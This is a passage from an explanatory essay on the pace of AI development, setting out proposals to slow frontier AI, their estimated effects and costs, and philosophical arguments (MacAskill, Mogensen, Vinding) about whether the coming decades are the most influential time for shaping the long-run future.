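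The same is true within a country. Almost everyone might now support laws to stop a small group from taking complete control, but people who begin to expect such power for themselves will resist those laws. AI researchers can also influence their employers by threatening to leave, but will lose that influence when AI can do their jobs.

Signing early is not enough, though, because the winner could break its promise unless a way to enforce the agreement arrived in time.

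### Proposals to slow AI down

Governments and companies could try to slow the technology instead of trying to decide faster. On 30 November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

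Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. Both views can be right, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead over a competitor in six weeks while the research that leads to dangerous capabilities continues at Anthropic and everywhere else.

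Other proposals would have larger effects:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before each new model may help with AI research | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | 3.5–5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
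| A 15% cap on the computing power used to make AI more capable | About a year | An intelligence explosion |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei recommends that legislation require the 60-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that even the longer wait achieves little because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the new one waits. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and would also have auditors check how companies use their computers.

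All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

### What a slowdown would have to cover

These measures would mostly delay the start of the approach to technological maturity without lengthening it. Suppose the approach takes 25 years, with each year bringing as much progress as ten ordinary years. If governments delay the start by a year, people have one more year to prepare, but the approach still takes 25 years. To stretch it to a century, governments would have to limit progress to 2.5 ordinary years per year for the whole century.

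Limits on AI development alone might not achieve that. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, counts ordinary years of progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. A law could stop AI from improving but still let people use existing models to speed up work in all these fields. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that accepts limits on its research raises the share of its computing power serving customers from 19% to 51%. Some of those customers would be designing chips, robots or weapons.

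A slowdown that lengthened the approach would therefore have to cover:

- research on AI itself, including improvements made after pretraining
- the use of existing AI in other research that could shift power, above all military research
- the building of robots and automated factories, which could continue with designs already known
- every country capable of doing these things.

A limit on one stage of AI development tends to shift effort to another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree not to train models beyond a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until people can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as part of a larger package. Pachocki acknowledges that the limit would not account for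 advances made outside pretraining.

Including every country is the hardest requirement to meet. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down alone for much longer than that without losing its lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one.

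The British government hopes to reach an international agreement on AI in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes a "Manchester Compact" with four parts. First, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts must be able to check developers' work. Fourth, AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

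None of the four limits how fast companies develop AI, but the compact might make such a limit possible later, because inspectors who could check a company's safety work would be better placed to check its pace. Even without a limit, the compact will be hard to agree on. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

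A short slowdown at the right moment could still be worth far more than its length suggests. In the example of the two rival states, if the weapon were due six months before verification, a one-year pause in weapons research would let verification arrive first. The states would have to agree to the pause before they could verify it, but it is easier to ask them to trust each other for a year than for a century.

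### The costs of slowing down

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Another is the loss of AI's potential benefits, especially in medicine. About 60 million people die each year, so if a treatment would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. A slowdown that exempted medical research would avoid some of these deaths, but the same biological knowledge can often help someone design a disease.

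Governments could also abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules might let a government hold back every company except a favoured one, causing the concentration of power that a slowdown is supposed to prevent. If only some countries regulate, the others could take the lead.

Delaying training might make later progress more abrupt. If companies are barred from training new models but keep discovering better methods, the next model they train will be a much bigger improvement on the last. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, therefore prefers to delay the use of new models and let training continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that improving AI software faster now could make the later explosion gentler, because less room for improvement would remain when AI took over the research. But the explosion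 would also start sooner, and making it gentler is not worth that if governments are not ready.

A longer approach also means more years in which something could go wrong. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, a twenty-year approach carries a risk of about 18% and a forty-year approach about 33%. Halving the speed therefore reduces the total risk only if it cuts the yearly risk by more than half. It might do so if most of the danger comes from haste, because officials would have more time for each decision and defences could catch up. If the danger comes mainly from rivals who distrust one another and already have the weapons, going slower would leave them facing each other for longer.

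## Whether the coming decades matter more than later centuries

Even if the next few decades help determine the long-run future, they may not be the best time to try to influence it. People living in 2300 might know more and have better opportunities. MacAskill compares times by their influentialness, the expected good that someone can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly.

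### Spending now or saving for later

Direct spending funds work such as research on how to verify a treaty. Investing sets money aside to grow, and MacAskill also counts time spent recruiting more people who want to do good impartially as investing. At 5% a year after inflation, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it outpaces the world economy by one percentage point a year, its share of that economy grows about sevenfold over the same period. Two centuries are a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, so someone who cares equally about all of it seems to lose little by waiting. They have a reason to spend now only if the present offers unusually good opportunities.

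Influentialness depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of human history but had no way of knowing this. That moment was pivotal but not influential, because nobody could have used it deliberately. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of entering politics would have been highly influential, even if they said nothing.

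The prospect of technological maturity weakens the case for saving, because money can't change an outcome that is already fixed. Over fifty years at 5%, an investment grows about 11.5-fold. With a 10% chance that the outcome becomes fixed in the meantime, savers can still expect to do about ten times as much useful spending as they could today. With a 90% chance, the expected gain is only about 15%. That gain could easily disappear, because donors usually fund the best projects first, so extra money does less good.

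### The base-rate argument

MacAskill argues that we should start out thinking it extremely unlikely that we live at the most influential time. He takes the claim to mean that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. Before looking at any evidence, he says, people should treat themselves as random draws from everyone who will ever exist, a principle that philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. The same principle gives a random Scot a chance of 100 in 5.4 million of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland. The argument then runs:

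1. Suppose 100 trillion people are still to come. A million of them is one in 100 million, so that is the starting probability.
2. Evidence changes the odds by its Bayes factor, the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.
3. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about ten million.
4. A randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3. Statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive.

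A hundred trillion future people is a conservative estimate. If humanity settled one in a thousand of the galaxy's stars, a trillion trillion people might follow, and the starting probability would be about the same as the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row.

The evidence that the present is decisive is mostly informal arguments about future events. MacAskill thinks it is more likely that those arguments contain a mistake than that their conclusion is true, since people easily overrate the events around them. In ancient China, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to crush the rival lords at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after unifying China, although the idea of a single Chinese state has lasted more than two thousand years.

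MacAskill made an earlier version of the argument in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which considered centuries instead of people and started from a prior probability of 1 in 100,000. He guessed that at least one in a hundred past centuries would have looked decisive to people living then, which limits the Bayes factor to 100 and the resulting probability to about 1 in 1,000. After weighing other considerations, he put the probability for the present century at 0.1% to 1%, though he said these numbers felt made up.

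The question is easier to answer about centuries than about individual people. Even if the million most influential people were all among the eight billion alive today, a randomly chosen living person would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one of them. A probability of 1 in 10 would require knowing more about the person, such as their wealth or profession.

The size of the future also matters less than it seems to, because we know we live early in it. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If the million most influential people who will ever live were all among those 100 billion, each of the 100 billion would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of the million, whether 100 trillion or a trillion trillion people came later. The disagreement is therefore about whether early times are likely to matter most.

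MacAskill accepts that people may have some extra influence while everyone lives on one planet. They can communicate with almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message to even the nearest star takes four years. Each person's resources are also a larger share of the total than they would be in a civilization that spanned the galaxy. But he thinks people may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and these advantages would last just as long. They help explain why the next ten thousand years might matter more than later millennia, but not why this century would matter more than the rest of that period.

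### Mogensen's reply

MacAskill's version of the claim that the present is decisive assumes that humanity will have an astronomical number of descendants. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this is a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit called the present decisive partly because humanity might not survive it, but anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction, because it implies that humanity will last.

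Without that assumption, the starting probability must be averaged over futures of different sizes. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, this probability is the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000,000. Dividing 1 by the average of N gives about 1 in 500,000. But the average of 1/N is about 1 in 20, because there is a 50% chance that only ten million people are still to come, in which case the probability is 1 in 10.

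Mogensen applies this to the real world by supposing a 10% chance that the present generation, 7.7 billion people at the time, is the last. The starting probability is then at least 1 in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure for a galaxy-wide future.

The correction is sound, but it supports concern about extinction more than it supports the argument from maturity. All the added probability comes from futures in which few people live after us, but an early decision about values matters so much only if very many people do. MacAskill had already corrected the starting probability in his blog post in 2020. He explained there that the claim worth discussing is that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. The starting probability that both are true is still low.

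### Why fast progress might single out a period

The argument MacAskill calls the strongest on the other side starts from the speed of technological progress. Suppose the long-run future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, such as advanced AI or an especially dangerous weapon. The faster technology advances, the more likely civilization is to reach one of them in any given year. If one such invention lay somewhere in the next thousand years of progress at the ordinary pace, with every point equally likely, a century at that pace would have a 10% chance of reaching it. At ten times that pace, a decade would have the same chance.

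Fast growth can't last, since even 2% a year would outgrow the galaxy's supply of atoms within 10,000 years. So anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within about 10,000 years of now. If civilization lasts a billion years, a 10,000-year period picked at random would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the most influential time. Taking the limit on growth into account raises the probability 10,000-fold, so a very low starting probability need not stay low.

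But MacAskill points out that this argument doesn't favour the present century over others in the next few thousand years. If the 10% is spread evenly over 10,000 years, each century gets 0.1%. Someone deciding whether to spend or save would still have good reason to save, because the best opportunity would probably come long after they died.

In *The future of growth*, Vinding supports a similar view with a different argument, suggesting that small changes during the fastest growth might have the largest lasting effects. If civilization lasts a trillion years, growth must be close to zero for nearly all of that time, and people will look back on the few centuries around ours as civilization's childhood. Vinding compares this period to the inflation of a patterned balloon. Marks on the surface as the balloon inflates grow with it, while marks added at other times don't leave as large an imprint.

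Vinding finds this plausible but far from clear. Small changes might matter most when absolute growth is largest, which would be later, when a bigger economy adds more each year even at a lower percentage rate. Or they might have mattered most in the distant past, when one person was a much larger fraction of humanity. The balloon analogy doesn't show which measure to use. MacAskill's version is more informative because it gives a mechanism, which depends on how fast important inventions arrive, regardless of how fast the economy grows.

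### If the fast period ends within decades

MacAskill's caveat depends on fast progress lasting for thousands of years. If automated research produced most of the remaining important inventions within fifty years, later centuries would fall outside the fast period, and the same reasoning would point to those fifty years. He doesn't draw this inference in the chapter, but it follows if we keep his 10% and shorten the period it applies to.

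The inference needs two further conditions. The fast period must actually end soon, and its end must fix outcomes that matter in the long run. As an illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance of the first and, if it happens, a 50% chance of the second. Multiplying these by MacAskill's 10% gives a 1% chance that the most influential time falls in the next fifty years. More sceptical or more confident readers can put in their own numbers:

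| Chance that the fast period ends within 50 years | Chance that its end then fixes outcomes | Chance that the most influential time falls in those 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 70% | 3.5% |

For comparison, spreading the 10% evenly over 10,000 years gives each fifty-year period a 0.05% chance. The middle row's figure of 1% is twenty times higher and matches the top of MacAskill's 2019 range.

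These results are probably too low for anyone who accepts the probabilities in the first two columns. The 10% already reflects doubt about whether fast periods decide anything, so multiplying it by the chance that outcomes become fixed counts some of that doubt twice. If the important inventions all arrived within fifty years and outcomes became fixed once they stopped, a 50% chance might be more reasonable than 10%. The middle row would then rise to 5%.

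Fast growth could also end for a reason that does not support the inference. MacAskill notes that progress in the richest countries has slowed and that population may shrink by the end of the century. If research faded because there were fewer researchers, many critical inventions would remain to be made, slowly, over the following millennia. The inference therefore requires that fast growth end because civilization has found most of the inventions that could overturn a social order. Whether that happens depends on how soon automated research could find them, and the evidence about this is uncertain.

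Fast progress could also bring forward events that might otherwise make later centuries more influential than ours. MacAskill's blog post lists several candidates, including the founding of a world government and the first settlement of other solar systems. Settlement might take so long to pay off that most buyers would ignore it, so people who cared about the distant future could buy huge influence cheaply. At the ordinary pace of progress, that opportunity might be many centuries away. But MacAskill's later essay for Forethought estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to the galaxies within reach, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. An industrial explosion could therefore make settlement possible soon after an intelligence explosion, bringing decisions that seemed to belong to separate eras into the same few decades.

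### Whether later people will know better

MacAskill's other argument against the present being the most influential time is that influentialness has risen over time, mainly because people have learned more, and we should expect it to keep rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and saw nothing wrong with slavery. Few people today would want that person to have spent money on shaping the distant future instead of passing it on to later generations. Nobody worked out the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s. People in 2300 may see our plans as similarly misguided, and MacAskill adds that our best efforts could do harm if our moral views are mistaken enough.

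Mogensen finds the distinction between spending and investing too unclear to support this argument. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, yet he treats shaping a society's values through its religious institutions as possible direct spending. If investment instead meant using resources for a distant benefit, nearly everything longtermists do would be investment, and they would have no choice to make between spending and investing.

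Mogensen also points out that even if direct spending achieves more over time, that does not by itself show whether to save. Suppose a million dollars available in 1600 would have done 1 unit of good whether spent directly or invested, and a million dollars today would do 100 units either way. Direct spending has become much more valuable, but saving is still no better. MacAskill would have to show that saving has the advantage now.

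The case for passing money on to later generations is strongest while knowledge is growing quickly. MacAskill expects that growth to slow eventually, and says in a footnote that people alive as knowledge nears a plateau might well want to spend large sums at especially pivotal moments. If automated research brought technological maturity within decades, most scientific knowledge would level off at the same time. Someone in 2500 might then understand the world little better than someone in 2075, and have less of the future left to influence.

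Moral understanding might keep improving long after technology has matured. MacAskill considers it the most important part of our advantage over people in 1600, and the limits of engines or computers don't imply that moral progress will end at the same time. But later generations could use their better moral views to shape the long-run future only if the people or institutions in control were willing to listen. If outcomes were already fixed, even a major moral discovery in 2500 might change very little.

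None of this shows that the best time to act is today. People a few years further into the transition could have much better advice from AI and a clearer idea of which dangers are real. In an example from MacAskill, we have a 60% chance of making the right decision about how to use some resources, and people a few years from now would have an 80% chance. If there is a 10% chance that they will have lost control of the decision by then, waiting gives a 72% chance of success and is the better choice. Waiting remains better until the chance of losing control passes 25%, or about 62% if the resources also double in the meantime.

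In July 2026, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* presented a conversation in which MacAskill and Davidson argued that most philanthropic money should be spent during an intelligence explosion rather than before it. They thought investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that AI able to replace human staff would let charities expand without finding and training people. They also discussed reasons for doubt. New donors might crowd out earlier ones, and donors might need years of practical experience to learn to give well, which AI reasoning could not shorten.

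Manifund's reply the following month, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, put more weight on those doubts. MacAskill had suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, but Manifund recommended 30–50%. In its example, a billion dollars given now is half of the year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI stock will have grown tenfold too, and the ten billion will be about 1% of a trillion-dollar total.

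The donor's share matters if everyone is funding the same limited set of projects, but much less if AI workers make it possible to fund a thousand useful ones at once. Manifund's other objection, that humans may have lost much of their influence by the time AI can run a foundation, is more closely related to the argument from maturity. Both sides still expect the important opportunities to come within years. They disagree about whether to spend before or during the transition, and neither recommends keeping the money for people in 2300.

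Another of MacAskill's points against periods of fast change is that they take away an advantage that people who care about the distant future have in a stable world. In a stable world, these people can set up a project that will pay off in two hundred years and be fairly confident that it will still make sense. They also have little competition for such projects, because most people prefer quicker results. When invention is rapid, a fund set up today to train human diplomats in 2080 might be useless by 2035 if AI had taken over most negotiations.

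Rapid change makes long-term planning harder, which makes the coming decades less influential. It hinders plans with many steps over many years more than it hinders a law or treaty that changes who holds power when progress speeds up. Long-term planning might become much easier after technological maturity. If the long-run future were still open then, people living at that time could be more influential than we are, because they would have both stable conditions and better knowledge.

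### The one-third estimate

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill revised his earlier scepticism. He had reasoned mainly from the outside view, which treats the present as a typical time and expects past trends to continue. Since 2017 he had informally compared this approach with the inside view, which uses detailed models of how particular things work. He thought people using the inside view had made better predictions about Covid-19, solar power and AI. He acknowledged that the expert forecasters known as superforecasters did not share many of his new views.

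He also gave a reason to think the next five to ten years are special even if they don't bring technological maturity. Spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If AI spending were 1% of world output and its share doubled every year, it would reach 64% in six years and could not double again. AI progress is likely to be unusually rapid while spending can grow that fast, whatever happens afterwards.

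In an essay for Forethought that year, MacAskill estimated that this century will reduce the variance of the future's possible values by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. It falls when events rule out some of the very good or very bad futures, but also when they merely make one kind of future much more likely.

A fall of a third in the variance of the future's value can still leave much open. Suppose that value depends equally on three independent questions: who governs, how people treat digital minds, and how they divide the resources of space. If this century settles the first and doesn't affect the others, the variance falls by a third. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance and closer to the everyday idea of a range, falls by only about 18%. Later generations would still face two questions as important as the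 one already settled.

Removing a third of the variance this century is also compatible with very different views about how this century compares with later ones. If every century removed a third of the remaining variance, this one would remove 33% of today's total, the next 22% and the one after that 15%, so this century would matter most, but not by much. If the remaining two-thirds disappeared evenly over the next million centuries, this century would remove 500,000 times as much variance as any of them.

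The estimate is MacAskill's own judgement of how much will be settled, not of how much anyone can influence the outcome. A war between equally matched powers might settle much of how the future goes, but if the result depended on luck, a donor or official could have done little to change it. This century could therefore settle more than any other without being the most influential, if people in a later century had a better chance of steering what remained.
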